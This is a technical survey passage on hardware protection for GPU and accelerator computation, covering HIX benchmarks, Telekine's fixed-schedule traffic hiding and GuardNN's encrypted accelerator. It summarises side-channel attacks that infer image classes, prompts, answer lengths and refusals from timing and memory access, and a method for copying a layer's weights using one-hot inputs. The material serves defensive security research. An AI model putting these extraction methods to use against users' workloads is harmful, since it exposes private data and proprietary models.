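For the largest matrices, HIX makes addition take about 2.3 times as long but slows multiplication by only 6.3%. The extra time is almost the same for both operations in every row of the table, because both copy two matrices in and one out and so need the same amount of encryption. This time is a smaller share of the total for multiplication because each entry of the product needs 11,264 multiplications, while each entry of the sum needs a single addition. For n × n matrices, the data grows with n² and the work of multiplication with n³, so the relative overhead of multiplication falls as the matrices grow.

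From one row of the table to the next, HIX's overhead grows by about 2 milliseconds per additional megabyte, or some 500 MB per second. At that rate, the 48 MB of the smallest matrices should add nearly 100 milliseconds, but HIX added only 8 to 10. This is probably because HIX starts a task slightly faster than Gdev does, which Jang and colleagues also noticed in other programs. A fixed reduction of about 90 milliseconds would fit all four rows.

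That saving lowers the headline figure, an average slowdown of 26.8% on nine programs from Rodinia, a standard collection of GPU benchmarks. Three of the nine ran clearly faster with protection than without it: Hotspot (108 milliseconds instead of 212), LU decomposition (219 instead of 272) and nearest neighbours (97 instead of 179). These are short programs that copy at most 32 MB, so the time saved at startup outweighs the time added by encryption. The average counts their speedups as negative overheads. The other six programs are about 59% slower on average, which is a better guide to how much protection slows short jobs of this kind.

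Programs that copy a lot of data and compute little slowed down the most. Pathfinder, which moves 256 MB to the GPU, went from 246 to 626 milliseconds, a slowdown of 154%. Back propagation was 81.5% slower, and Needleman-Wunsch, a method for aligning sequences, was 70.1% slower. Gaussian elimination, which copies 64 MB but spends 88% of its time computing, ran slightly faster with HIX (2,420 milliseconds instead of 2,466).

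The benchmark SRAD took 172 milliseconds longer although it copies only 48 MB, the same amount as the smallest matrices, so copying doesn't explain all of the overhead. Waiting for acknowledgements may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues built their own version of HIX on an emulated Arm machine, to compare it with CRONUS, and found that it sent an encrypted request to the GPU enclave for each control message to the hardware. The sender has to wait for an acknowledgement before continuing, so a program with many small operations spends much of its time waiting. It is uncertain whether this slowed SRAD, because Jang and colleagues do not break down its overhead this way.

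In the same experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained four neural networks on a newer NVIDIA card, the RTX 2080, and their reimplementation of HIX added about 5.3% to the computing time. HIX was a rival to their own design and they ran it on different hardware, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast a real HIX processor would be. But it is consistent with the matrix results, since training does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it copies.

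### Several users on one GPU

HIX gives each user's enclave its own GPU context, with separate virtual addresses and a separate key. The GTX 580 can run only one context at a time, and it switches when the current context has no kernels waiting. The GPU enclave has to clear memory between users so that no user can read data left by another.

Switching between users is slow, and HIX does more of it because each user also runs encryption and decryption kernels. Jang and colleagues ran the Rodinia programs for two users at once and compared the times with unprotected Gdev serving one user. Gdev took 1.35 times as long on average and HIX took 1.96 times as long, so HIX was 45.2% slower than Gdev under the same load. With four users, the figures were 2.14 and 2.99, a difference of 39.7%. Sharing the GPU was still faster than having HIX serve the four users one after another, which took 5.02 times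 as long as Gdev needed for one. Jang and colleagues expected a much smaller slowdown on NVIDIA's Volta generation, which can run kernels from separate address spaces at the same time, but they did not test it.

### What the locked path leaves exposed

HIX protects only the path between the software and the GPU, so an attacker with physical access can bypass it. Wang and Oswald point out that data in GPU memory is unencrypted, as it is in Graviton. Tapping the PCIe link would yield only encrypted matrices, but an attacker with special hardware could inject packets, and the GPU cannot distinguish a forged command from a real one. A forged command could copy the decrypted matrices out. Graviton resists this attack because its command processor authenticates each command.

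HIX also rules out peer-to-peer transfers, in which one PCIe device reads or writes another's memory directly. Machines with several GPUs use these transfers to exchange data quickly. Under HIX, the data has to pass through host memory encrypted. Jiang and colleagues found this slower than direct exchange when they trained a small network on up to four GPUs.

This restriction also matters for security. The four translation checks apply only to software on the CPU, so they would not stop a network card or disk that the operating system had programmed to read the GPU's address region. Jang and colleagues state that peer-to-peer transfers are unavailable with a protected GPU, but they describe no hardware that would block them, and a real implementation would have to add some.

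HIX also lacks demand paging, which lets a program use more memory than the GPU has by fetching data from host memory when a kernel first accesses it. HIX requires all the data to be in GPU memory before a kernel starts. To support demand paging, HIX would have to encrypt each page and protect it against changes before returning it to the host. Jang and colleagues postponed this work because Gdev did not support demand paging.

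Moving the driver into an enclave requires every user to trust it. The GPU enclave holds the keys of all current users and controls all their contexts, so one exploitable bug could expose every job on the GPU. Wang and colleagues count about 300,000 lines of code in Gdev and 1.4 million in NVIDIA's official kernel driver. HIX moves only the critical functions, so the enclave would hold less than the whole driver. Even so, Graviton looks better on this point because it leaves the driver untrusted, though it requires a modified GPU.

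### Other accelerators on PCIe

Jang and colleagues argue that HIX can protect any unmodified accelerator that connects to the CPU over an I/O interconnect. Their talk ends by describing a machine in which a GPU, a smart solid-state drive and another accelerator each have their own enclave, but they built only the GPU version.

The claim holds for access control because none of the mechanisms depend on what the device computes. The GECS stores a device number, the TGMR stores addresses, and the lockdown protects routing registers that every PCIe device has. Jiang and colleagues suggest using HIX to give AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs the protected device access they then lacked. Later PCIe security standards also address this gap.

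The rest of the design depends heavily on the device. Developers have to adapt each accelerator's driver to run inside an enclave. The prototype's driver, Gdev, was an easy case because it is open source and checks for finished work by reading the GPU's registers, so it does not need the operating system to deliver interrupts. Wang and colleagues observe that accelerators share DMA and MMIO but differ in their drivers, libraries and ways of running a task, and that some of the libraries are closed source. Of the 51 designs they surveyed, 43 support only one type of accelerator.

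HIX also works with only one family of processors. Wang et al. note in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* that it relies on SGX, which Arm devices do not have. An Arm version would need different hardware checks, even with the same GPU.

Decryption is a harder obstacle. HIX can use DMA safely only because a GPU can be programmed to take part in a key exchange and run a decryption kernel. A neural-network chip that does little besides multiply matrices may be unable to do either. Its driver enclave would then have to send all data unencrypted over MMIO, the slow route that HIX uses DMA to avoid, or the manufacturer would have to add an encryption engine to the chip. Adding the engine would remove HIX's main advantage over Graviton, which is that it works with unmodified hardware.

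## Telekine: hiding the timing of GPU work from the cloud host

HIX and Graviton encrypt the data sent to the GPU, but the host can still record when the GPU receives work and when it finishes. Hunt and colleagues found that these times reveal information about the data, and they designed Telekine to hide them.

### What kernel times reveal about an image

A neural network that classifies images consists of layers, and a GPU runs roughly one kernel for each layer. When a kernel finishes, an ordinary GPU raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the CPU respond to the device. The operating system handles these interrupts, so a malicious operating system can record when each one arrives and work out how long every kernel ran, even if the image is encrypted.

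Hunt and colleagues tried this on ResNet50, a widely used network that had already learned to sort pictures from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. They recorded the kernel times for many pictures and trained a second classifier on the times alone. An attacker could do the same with pictures of their own, without any of the victim's data. (For convenience, Hunt and colleagues took the times from a function in the GPU's runtime library, not from the operating system.)

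With two possible classes, the timing classifier identified an image's class 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 55% with three classes and 42% with four. With 30 classes it was still more than 1.9 times as accurate as guessing, but that can mean an accuracy of little more than 6%. A classifier that used only the total running time did hardly better than chance, so the useful information was in the pattern of timings across layers.

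Services often process images in batches, but this does not always hide the signal. Hunt and colleagues built batches of 32 images from four classes and tried to identify the most common class. Accuracy rose to 65% when all 32 images came from one class, because a larger batch amplifies the differences and evens out unusual images. It was 50% when 80% of the images came from one class, and 29% when only a quarter did, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

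Hunt and colleagues suspect that the GPU takes a different amount of time to multiply by zero. When they repeated the attack on a network whose weights were all zero, so that every product was zero whatever the picture showed, the attack's accuracy fell almost to chance. The trained network had no zero weights, so the zeros would have to arise in the data passing between its layers. This is plausible, because ResNet replaces negative intermediate values with zero, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. A chip whose layers always took the same time would avoid this problem, and GuardNN's designers claim theirs is one.

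The main experiment used an AMD GPU. The attack was much less effective in preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs, so it is weaker evidence that NVIDIA's protected GPUs are vulnerable. The attacker also has to know a short list of possible classes. A hospital that checks scans for one disease has only two classes, healthy and diseased, but these usually look far more alike than two ImageNet classes do.

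### Keeping the program on the user's machine

Hunt and colleagues decided against hiding the program's behaviour by running it and its GPU libraries in a CPU enclave in the cloud, with a fast connection to the GPU. Their reason was that the makers of CPU TEEs leave side-channel protection to the programmer, who would have to rewrite the program so that nothing the host can observe depends on secret data. This is hard, requires the source code, and can make the program very slow. They cite Opaque, a data analysis system in which this kind of protection makes queries take 1.6 to 46 times as long.

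Later attacks on confidential VMs support their decision. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, reconstructed both the prompts and the answers of a language model running on the CPU inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The model's software skipped the weights of inactive neurons to save time. The host could block access to chosen memory pages and see which ones the program then tried to read, so it learned which neurons were active for each token (a word or part of a word). Watching 100 neurons was enough for a BLEU score above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match with the original text, and the monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%. The attack works only if the attacker has a copy of the model's weights and the software skips inactive neurons. But Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, warn more broadly that language models handling users' prompts inside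 TDX are exposed if the hypervisor is compromised.

Telekine therefore runs the program and its libraries on the user's own machine, which the user has to trust anyway. The machine doesn't need a GPU. A library called libTelekine intercepts the program's GPU calls and forwards them over the network. Other systems already used this technique, called API remoting, to share GPUs. In the cloud, a program called the relay passes the commands to the GPU.

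Telekine does not trust the relay and treats it almost as part of the network. The user's machine and the GPU protect every message with authenticated encryption and a sequence number, so the relay can delay or drop messages but cannot read them or change them unnoticed.

### Two queues that never wait for each other

Telekine makes its messages data-oblivious, meaning that their timing and size don't depend on the secret data. It sends a fixed number of messages of fixed size at fixed intervals. It splits anything too large, pads anything too small, and sends dummy messages when there is no work to send.

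This is an old idea, but two features of GPUs make it difficult to apply. The host can distinguish kernel launches from copies, because launches go through a command queue in MMIO space and copies use DMA. Telekine gives each its own schedule instead of disguising one as the other. Copies to and from the GPU also have separate schedules, since an observer on the network can see which way the data is moving.

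The other difficulty is that commands wait for one another. A program normally puts its commands into a stream, a queue that runs them in order. If it launches a kernel and then requests a copy of the result, the copy begins when the kernel ends, so the time of the copy reveals how long the kernel ran.

Telekine replaces each stream with an ExecStream, which carries the program's kernels, and an XferStream, which carries the data. The XferStream never waits for the ExecStream, so copies leave on schedule whether or not the kernels have finished. But the kernels must still wait for their input, and the program must not receive a result before the GPU has computed it. Telekine enforces this order inside the GPU, where the host cannot observe it, using tagged buffers. Each is an area of protected GPU memory with room at the end for a tag, a number that marks the arrival of a particular piece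 of data.

### Three commands under the fixed schedule

A program on the hospital's machine might send one picture to the GPU, run a kernel on it and request the result. For neural networks, Hunt and colleagues used a schedule that launches 512 kernels every 15 milliseconds and transfers 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours takes about 150 KB, so libTelekine pads it to 1 MB to fill the scheduled transfer.

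The program's three commands become the following:

1. libTelekine chooses a tagged buffer and a tag, t0, for the picture. It places three launches in the ExecStream's queue: a small kernel called copy_in, the program's own kernel, and another small kernel called copy_out. They leave in the next launch slots, and dummy launches fill the rest of the 512.
2. On the GPU, copy_in starts and repeatedly checks the tagged buffer for t0. The program's kernel is behind it in the same stream and has to wait.
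3. libTelekine encrypts the padded picture and sends it in the next transfer slot. The relay copies it to a staging area in unprotected GPU memory. A kernel on the XferStream then decrypts it into the tagged buffer and writes t0 at the end.
4. copy_in finds t0 and moves the picture to where the program's kernel expects it. That kernel now starts, and the host receives no sign that it has.
5. When the program's kernel finishes, copy_out puts the result into a second tagged buffer and adds another tag, t1.
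6. Every 30 milliseconds, the XferStream encrypts whatever is in the second buffer and sends it to the user's machine. libTelekine decrypts it and looks for t1. If t1 is missing, the result isn't ready, and libTelekine discards the data and tries again at the next slot.

The host sees 1 MB leave every 30 milliseconds, whether or not it contains a result. When the program has nothing to transfer, the XferStream carries dummy data of the same size.

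Delaying messages on purpose reveals nothing to the host, because the schedule does not depend on the secret data. The user's machine must also track the GPU's progress, for example when a program waits for all its work to finish. libTelekine inserts kernels that increase a counter after earlier kernels complete, and copies the counter back in the regular transfers.

### How much bandwidth the schedule takes

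The fixed schedule uses the same bandwidth whether the GPU is busy or idle. Sending 1 MB each way every 30 milliseconds uses 533 Mb/s (16 million bits per 0.03 seconds), the figure Hunt and colleagues give for all their workloads.

This figure appears to leave out the launches. Each takes 320 bytes, so 512 of them every 15 milliseconds add about 87 Mb/s, for a total of roughly 620 Mb/s. The graph algorithms use only 32 launches per interval, which adds 5.5 Mb/s. The omission did not affect the measurements, because the test network allowed 1 Gb/s. But training a neural network this way would require a connection that can sustain about 280 GB per hour.

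The schedule also limits the GPU to receiving about 33 MB of pictures per second, at 1 MB every 30 milliseconds. Unprotected ResNet training on the AMD card used about 20 MB per second, which is within that limit. A GPU ten times as fast would need about 200 MB per second, or 1.6 Gb/s in one direction, more than the whole test connection could carry.

### What Telekine needs from the GPU

Telekine protects communication and relies on a TEE in the GPU to protect the computation. Graviton provides most of what it needs, including protected memory, encrypted commands and attestation. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of accelerator TEEs, put the two designs in the same group because both place control in the GPU's command processor. Telekine asks for several further things:

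- Tenants who share the GPU must not learn anything from each other, which Graviton does not guarantee. Hunt and colleagues simply assume that no leaks arise between tenants, and suggest running only one tenant at a time as the cautious way to ensure this.
- The GPU must not raise an interrupt when a kernel finishes.
- It must accept dummy launches that the host cannot tell from real ones.
- It must take commands from its queue at a steady rate, discard the dummies and store the real launches internally until they can run. If it waited for each kernel to finish, the queue would fill up during long kernels, and the host could see this from how often the encrypted contents changed.
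- It must switch off its performance counters or refuse to report them. These are hardware counters that record activity such as memory accesses, and earlier attackers had used them to identify the websites a GPU was drawing.

Hunt and colleagues consider these additions easier to provide than the basic TEE, because modern GPUs have programmable control processors whose firmware could do much of the work. They did not build the TEE. Their prototype ran on ordinary AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 cards, and the relay decrypted the launch commands to imitate the time a protected GPU would need. They argue that most of the other requirements would not affect speed. The prototype could therefore be used to measure performance, but it did not protect anything because the untrusted relay held the decrypted commands.

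### Training

Hunt and colleagues compared Telekine with an unprotected program running on the same cloud machine as the GPU. On a simulated connection with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds, training with Telekine took 1.10 times as long for InceptionV3, 1.19 times for ResNet and 1.22 times for DenseNet, all image classifiers. Slowdowns were similar over a real connection between Dallas and Austin, ranging from 1.08 to 1.23 times.

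Much of this overhead comes from running the program far from its GPU. For ResNet, moving the program added 10 percentage points, encryption 5 and the fixed schedule 4. The schedule added 3 points for InceptionV3 and 6 for DenseNet. Hiding the timing therefore adds little running time for anyone who is already willing to run the program remotely and has the bandwidth.

Hunt and colleagues' figures depend on their changes to MXNet, a machine-learning library. They sent each colour value as one byte instead of four, which cut image traffic to a quarter, and removed unnecessary waits for the GPU. The second change also speeds up unprotected training, by about 6% for InceptionV3, 12% for ResNet and 29% for DenseNet. They do not state whether the unprotected program they compared against included this change. If it didn't, the real slowdown is larger than they report, especially for DenseNet.

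Telekine slows training more when the data centre is farther away, so a user would have to choose one close by. With a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds, as measured to an Amazon cloud server, training took 1.44 times as long as without protection for ResNet, 1.16 times for InceptionV3 and 1.49 times for DenseNet. At 50 milliseconds, the figures rose to 1.62, 1.30 and 2.09.

### Inference and graph algorithms

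Telekine is far slower at classifying a single picture. The table gives the time ResNet took to process one batch, in milliseconds.

| Pictures per batch | Simulated network, unprotected | Simulated network, Telekine | Slowdown | Dallas–Austin, unprotected | Dallas–Austin, Telekine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 273 | 13.7× | 20 | 200 | 10.0× |
| 8 | 42 | 270 | 6.4× | 69 | 241 | 3.5× |
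| 64 | 233 | 389 | 1.67× | 462 | 481 | 1.04× |
| 256 | 988 | 1,195 | 1.21× | not tested | not tested | – |

On the simulated network, Telekine takes as long to process one picture as eight, so nearly all of that time is a fixed delay of about a quarter of a second. At 64 pictures, the limit on transfers starts to add time. The batch has 9.2 MB of data and needs ten transfer slots, which take about 300 milliseconds and probably account for most of the batch's 389 milliseconds.

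Hunt and colleagues give the slowdown for inference as 0–8%, a figure for batches of 64 on the connection between Dallas and Austin. The simulated network, where the slowdown is 52% to 67% for the same batch size, is the more cautious guide. The slowdown is smaller on the Dallas–Austin connection because the unprotected version, which also has to receive the pictures over the network, loses more time there than Telekine does. For ResNet, the unprotected version's time rose from 233 milliseconds on the simulated network to 462 on the Dallas–Austin connection, while Telekine's rose from 389 to 481.

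Telekine is more practical for programs that do more computation per data transfer. In one test, an artificial program copied 16 MB to the GPU, computed for a set time, and copied 16 MB back. With 0.14 seconds of computation, the program took nearly eight times as long with Telekine as without protection. With 4.4 seconds, it took 22% longer.

Telekine slows graph algorithms relatively little, because they compute for about a minute. On a map of the roads of the United States, breadth-first search took 1.18 times as long with Telekine, shortest paths 1.21 times and PageRank, which ranks the points of a network by their connections, 1.29 times. With two GPUs, the slowdown rose to 1.38 times for breadth-first search and 1.41 times for shortest paths, because data passing between the GPUs had to travel to the user's machine and back. The second GPU still shortened breadth-first search with Telekine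 from about 64 to 50 seconds, compared with 54 to 36 seconds without Telekine.

Hunt and colleagues did not test a language model that generates text. Such a model produces one token at a time. If the program on the user's machine had to read each token before launching the next step, the fixed delay would apply to every token. A delay of a quarter of a second would limit the model to about four tokens per second. Keeping the whole loop on the GPU would avoid this but require changing the program.

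### What the host can still observe

The schedule reveals to the host what kind of work is running, because neural networks use 512 launches per interval and graph algorithms use 32. All the neural networks share one schedule, so the host cannot tell ResNet from DenseNet. A user who wants to hide even the kind of work can choose a more general schedule, which is slower.

The two streams can also interfere, since both run on the same GPU. If the program's kernels occupy the whole GPU, the small kernels that encrypt outgoing data may start late, and the host can see the delay in the transfer. Hunt and colleagues never saw this happen in their tests and think it would be hard to exploit. They expect the leak to disappear on GPUs that can give some kernels strict priority or interrupt others.

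Telekine lets users disguise a computation's total running time but doesn't require it, because total time revealed so little about the images in its experiment. That reasoning fails for language models. *Time Will Tell*, a 2024 paper on output token counts, explains that a language model needs roughly constant time for each token, so anyone who measures how long an answer takes can estimate its length. To hide that length, a user running a language model with Telekine would have to make all answers appear equally long or keep the dummy traffic going between answers.

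Attackers on the network can learn even more from services that stream their answers. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how to infer the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the response. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) applies similar methods to identify the model, the category of the prompt and the task of a group of cooperating AI agents. A malicious host sees the same packets, so putting the model in a TEE does not prevent these attacks. Telekine's messages would not reveal this information while the schedule is running, because they have standard sizes and leave at fixed times.

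### Leaks to other customers

Telekine's assumption that tenants learn nothing from each other has become harder to defend, because taking turns on a GPU is not enough to ensure it. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues attacked a GPU that switches between programs at short intervals, using the timing variations that this sharing causes. Isolating tenants by running one at a time would require giving each tenant the whole GPU until its job ends, as in the later Graphcore design.

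Dividing a GPU into partitions has similar weaknesses. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a leak between partitions on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU and can move memory pages between them automatically. A spy in one partition could use delays in these moves to estimate how many tokens a language model in another had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Telekine and Graviton disable unified memory, which moves pages between host and GPU on demand, because the movements reveal which memory a program uses. This would probably block the attack on GPU work, though the spy could also learn about programs that used only the CPU.

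Running workloads on separate GPUs may not stop timing leaks between them. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed an attacker with no special rights on one GPU and a language model on another in the same machine. The attacker repeatedly read its own buffer in host memory and timed each read. When the victim's GPU wrote to host memory, its writes competed with the attacker's reads for the same memory controller and slowed them down. The attacker could infer the length of each answer from how long the slowdown lasted, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For models that refuse briefly, it could also detect refusals with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy.

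The attack needs a victim that writes to host memory continuously, as happens when part of a model is kept there. A production serving system with short bursts of transfers did not leak measurably. Song and colleagues succeeded on only about two thirds of new victim processes. They used ordinary GPUs, so the attack doesn't show that a protected GPU leaks in the same way, but encryption alone would not stop the transfers from competing for memory.

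One of the defences they tested makes the victim touch the same amount of host memory whatever work it is doing, which reduced the attacker to guessing. Telekine's constant transfers should have much the same effect, although Hunt and colleagues designed them against a different attacker.

### Timing on NVIDIA's protected GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential mode meets one of Telekine's requirements. According to the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, it disables performance counters to close a side channel. *MoEcho* (2025) gives a reason to do so for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks called experts. GPU counters reveal how much work each expert receives, which depends on the user's text.

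The host can still observe other signals. On an H100 in confidential mode, the driver sends commands to the GPU's management processor through a queue in shared memory. Gu and colleagues found that the commands are encrypted but their headers are not, so the host can see when each command arrives and when the GPU has processed it. If a command takes up more than one slot in the queue, the host can use the number of slots to identify its type with high accuracy. The host can also change the positions at which the GPU and the driver read the queue, which might make them skip, repeat or reorder commands.

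Unified memory still works in this mode, whereas Telekine disables it. The GPU encrypts its reports of memory faults, but the host can see a pointer move each time a fault occurs. Gu and colleagues rate this as a low risk because faults are rare.

Gu and colleagues did not recover any user's input from these signals. They recommend encrypting the headers and either handling commands in constant time or adding random delays. Random delays are weaker than Telekine's schedule because an attacker who collects enough measurements can average out the noise.

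Gu and colleagues also could not determine what the host can learn from kernel launches, which Hunt and colleagues' attack depends on. The launches pass through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, so they could only infer how it protects them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on the next generation of GPUs, every kernel submission crosses an encrypted control path, which adds a fixed overhead. Encryption hides the contents of a submission, but hiding its timing would require dummy submissions like Telekine's. How much the kernel times on these GPUs reveal about a user's data is still an open question.

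## GuardNN: a neural-network accelerator that does not trust the host

Telekine keeps the program that controls the GPU on the user's own machine, so every result the program waits for must cross the network. GuardNN leaves that program on the untrusted host and lets the host choose every operation the accelerator performs. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) argue in *GuardNN* that this is safe on a chip that does little besides run neural networks, because its designers can leave out any instruction that would output a secret unencrypted.

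Such a chip needs few instructions. The 2022 version of *GuardNN* gives the example of Google's first TPU, a neural-network chip for data centres, which has about a dozen, five of them important. The software that divides the layers into pieces, orders the work and assigns memory is more complicated. Most accelerators can't run it efficiently, so it runs on the host CPU. *Customizing Trusted AI Accelerators for Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2020) pairs a modified accelerator with a CPU that already has a TEE, so users have to trust both chips and the channel between them. *GuardNN* instead leaves the host's software unprotected. Wang and colleagues explain that this can work for accelerators in general because the software can assign memory and manage tasks without seeing the data.

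The user has to trust the accelerator and its manufacturer, which puts a private key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Everything outside the chip may be hostile, including the accelerator's own memory chips. GuardNN protects the inputs, outputs, weights and all intermediate results. It doesn't hide the number, type and size of the network's layers, because the host needs this information to plan the work. Hua and colleagues also assume that one remote user owns both the network and the inputs.

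### One scan, from key exchange to result

GuardNN adds seven instructions to the accelerator's existing ones, which include Forward, the instruction that computes a layer. The chip also gains a microcontroller, a random number generator, a few counters, and an engine that encrypts all data on its way to memory. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to classify a scan with its own network:

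1. The host issues GetPK and forwards the accelerator's public key and certificate to the hospital, which checks them.
2. The hospital sends a fresh public key, and the host passes it on with InitSession. The accelerator erases everything left from earlier sessions and replies with a fresh public key of its own, signed with its private key. Both sides now derive the same session key, which the host cannot compute from the messages it relays. The accelerator also creates a random memory key, which stays on the chip.
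3. The hospital sends the network's structure unencrypted and its weights encrypted under the session key. The host plans the computation, loads the encrypted weights into memory and issues SetWeight. The accelerator decrypts the weights on the chip and writes them back to memory under the memory key.
4. SetInput does the same with the scan.
5. For each layer, the host issues SetReadCTR and then Forward. The accelerator encrypts each layer's results using a number from an on-chip counter, and it needs the same number to decrypt them for the next layer. The host can work out this number from its own schedule, and supplies it with SetReadCTR. Forward then decrypts the layer's weights and inputs on the chip, computes the layer, and writes the encrypted results to memory.
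6. After the last layer, ExportOutput decrypts the result with the memory key and encrypts it again under the session key. The host sends it to the hospital.

A user who also wants evidence that the host ran the right computation can request it with the seventh instruction, SignOutput. The accelerator can even scale and crop the scan, using matrix multiplications, so the host does not need to see it.

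### What a malicious host can do with the instructions

A malicious host can issue these instructions in any order. If it calls ExportOutput after the third layer, it gets a half-finished result encrypted under the hospital's key. If it gives SetReadCTR the wrong number, the next layer's input decrypts to noise, and whatever the accelerator computes from the noise also leaves the chip encrypted. If the host starts a session under its own key to read what the hospital left in memory, InitSession replaces the memory key, so nobody can decrypt the old data.

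The host also can't make the accelerator encrypt two pieces of data in exactly the same way, which would let an observer compare them. SetReadCTR affects only decryption, and the numbers used for encryption come from on-chip counters that only go up. The accelerator stops if one of these counters reaches its maximum. In all these cases the hospital may receive a useless answer, but the host gets only encrypted data.

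For the argument to hold, no instruction may let private data leave the chip unencrypted, and no instruction's running time or memory addresses may depend on secret values. If no single instruction reveals anything, no sequence of them does either, so the hospital's secrets are safe even when the host runs the wrong computation. Hua and colleagues call this confidentiality-only protection. When starting a session, the user chooses whether to add integrity protection, which detects changes to the data and the instructions.

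A CPU enclave, by contrast, needs integrity protection even for users who care only about secrecy. It runs arbitrary programs, and most useful programs have to output something unencrypted, such as a request to the operating system. The processor cannot distinguish a secret from a harmless request, so the program's code has to keep secrets out of its output. An attacker who could change a single address in that code might make the program send out its encryption key instead of the request.

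Without integrity protection, the hospital cannot tell a correct diagnosis from one the host produced by skipping half the layers. In simulation, encryption with integrity protection slowed the accelerator only slightly more than encryption alone, so few users would have much reason to turn integrity protection off. Keeping confidentiality separate from integrity is still useful when both are on, because a flaw in the integrity checks would not by itself expose the data.

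### When the model and the data have different owners

Many commercial services don't fit the assumption that one party owns both the model and the data. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, assume instead that the model's owner, the data's owner and the cloud provider all distrust each other. GuardNN uses one session key for weights, inputs and outputs. A model owner who holds that key can read customers' data, and a customer who holds it can decrypt the weights on their way to the accelerator.

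Giving each owner a separate key would not be enough. ExportOutput is safe in GuardNN because the person who can read the output already owns everything that went into it. If someone else owned the weights, a customer who cooperates with the host could have the host run a single layer and export the result. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the input is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the output is one column of that matrix (without its negative entries, if the layer sets those to zero). By repeating this with the 1 in each position, the customer could copy the layer's weights column by column.

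Dhar and colleagues describe a more direct version of this attack in the final account of their design, *GUARDAIN* (2025). On the Huawei chip they studied, the host could add a command that copies part of the model into the results, which the customer then decrypts. They conclude that data and models stay secret only if the accelerator also verifies the computation. For services of this kind, GuardNN therefore cannot guarantee confidentiality without also protecting integrity.

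### When the host can see how the user reacts

Confidentiality-only protection can also fail with a single owner, if the host can see what the owner does with a corrupted result. The accelerator encrypts memory by combining the data bit by bit with a pseudo-random sequence. Anyone who flips a bit of the encrypted data therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted data, even without knowing its value. Without integrity protection, the accelerator doesn't detect the change.

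Suppose one byte of the stored scan holds a pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255. Flipping the byte's highest bit raises the brightness by 128 if the bit was 0 and lowers it by 128 if the bit was 1. If only the brighter version would change the diagnosis, a host that can see whether the hospital calls the patient back learns the bit's original value.

This attack is hypothetical and would be slow. A user's reaction with two possible outcomes reveals at most one bit, and changing one pixel will rarely change a diagnosis, though the host could change many pixels at once. The security analysis by Hua and colleagues covers the user's connection, the memory, the instructions and side channels, but not the user's later behaviour. Integrity protection would stop the attack because the user would reject every altered result regardless of the secret bit, so the rejection would reveal nothing about that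 bit.

### When time or memory addresses depend on the data

Hunt and colleagues could identify images from kernel times because the GPU took longer to process some images than others. Hua and colleagues state that the timing and pattern of memory accesses in a neural-network accelerator without dynamic pruning do not depend on the inputs or the weights. They infer this from how such accelerators work and report no measurements of whether the time varies with the data.

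Dynamic pruning skips calculations that turn out not to matter for a particular input, such as multiplications by zero, so the time it saves depends on the input. Hua and colleagues emulated several pruning schemes in software and found that GuardNN's encryption still worked with them. They acknowledge that pruning would create new leaks through timing and memory accesses, which might need further protection. Pruning the network once, before it goes into use, avoids this problem because the smaller network then processes every input the same way.

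Some networks have data-dependent addresses even without pruning. A recommendation model looks up entries in a large table according to what a person has bought or watched. Encryption hides the entries but not their addresses, so an observer could see which ones the model read. Hua and colleagues simulate one such model, DLRM, but do not discuss this leak. Language models have a similar table with one entry for each token. If the accelerator reads that table from external memory, the addresses could reveal the entire prompt. A user who owns the model could avoid this by doing the lookup on their own machine.

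Mixture-of-experts models cause a further problem because the host schedules the layers. The host would have to know which experts the model had chosen for each token to issue the right Forward instructions, and GuardNN has no instruction for giving it that information. The accelerator could choose the experts itself, but the addresses from which it read their weights would reveal the choice. Running every expert for every token would hide the choice but lose most of the computational savings these models are designed to provide.

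Generating text also reveals the length of the answer, because a host that issues the instructions for each token can count the tokens. To hide the length, the accelerator would have to keep generating tokens up to a fixed maximum. If answers averaged 200 tokens and the maximum were 2,000, it would generate ten times as many tokens as necessary. The one language model that Hua and colleagues simulated, BERT, doesn't have this problem because it processes a text in a single pass.

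GuardNN's threat model also excludes leaks through power use and electromagnetic radiation. This gap matters because GuardNN is meant to withstand an attacker with physical access to the memory, who could probably measure power use too. Other researchers had already recovered an input image from the power use of a neural-network accelerator.

Treating the network's structure as public is easier to justify, since attackers have used memory accesses and timing to infer the structure of networks with encrypted weights. But a company that considers its model's design a trade secret would have to reveal it to the cloud provider.

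### The FPGA prototype

Hua and colleagues built GuardNN on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, by adding their protection to CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from Xilinx. They tested eight versions, with 128 to 1,024 multiplier blocks and 6-bit or 8-bit numbers, on four networks that classify ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Pictures per second, fastest version | Overhead across the eight versions |
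|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 349.7 | 0.2–0.6% |
| GoogleNet | 128.8 | 0.4–1.5% |
| ResNet | 48.5 | 1.2–3.1% |
| VGG | 27.6 | 0.6–0.9% |

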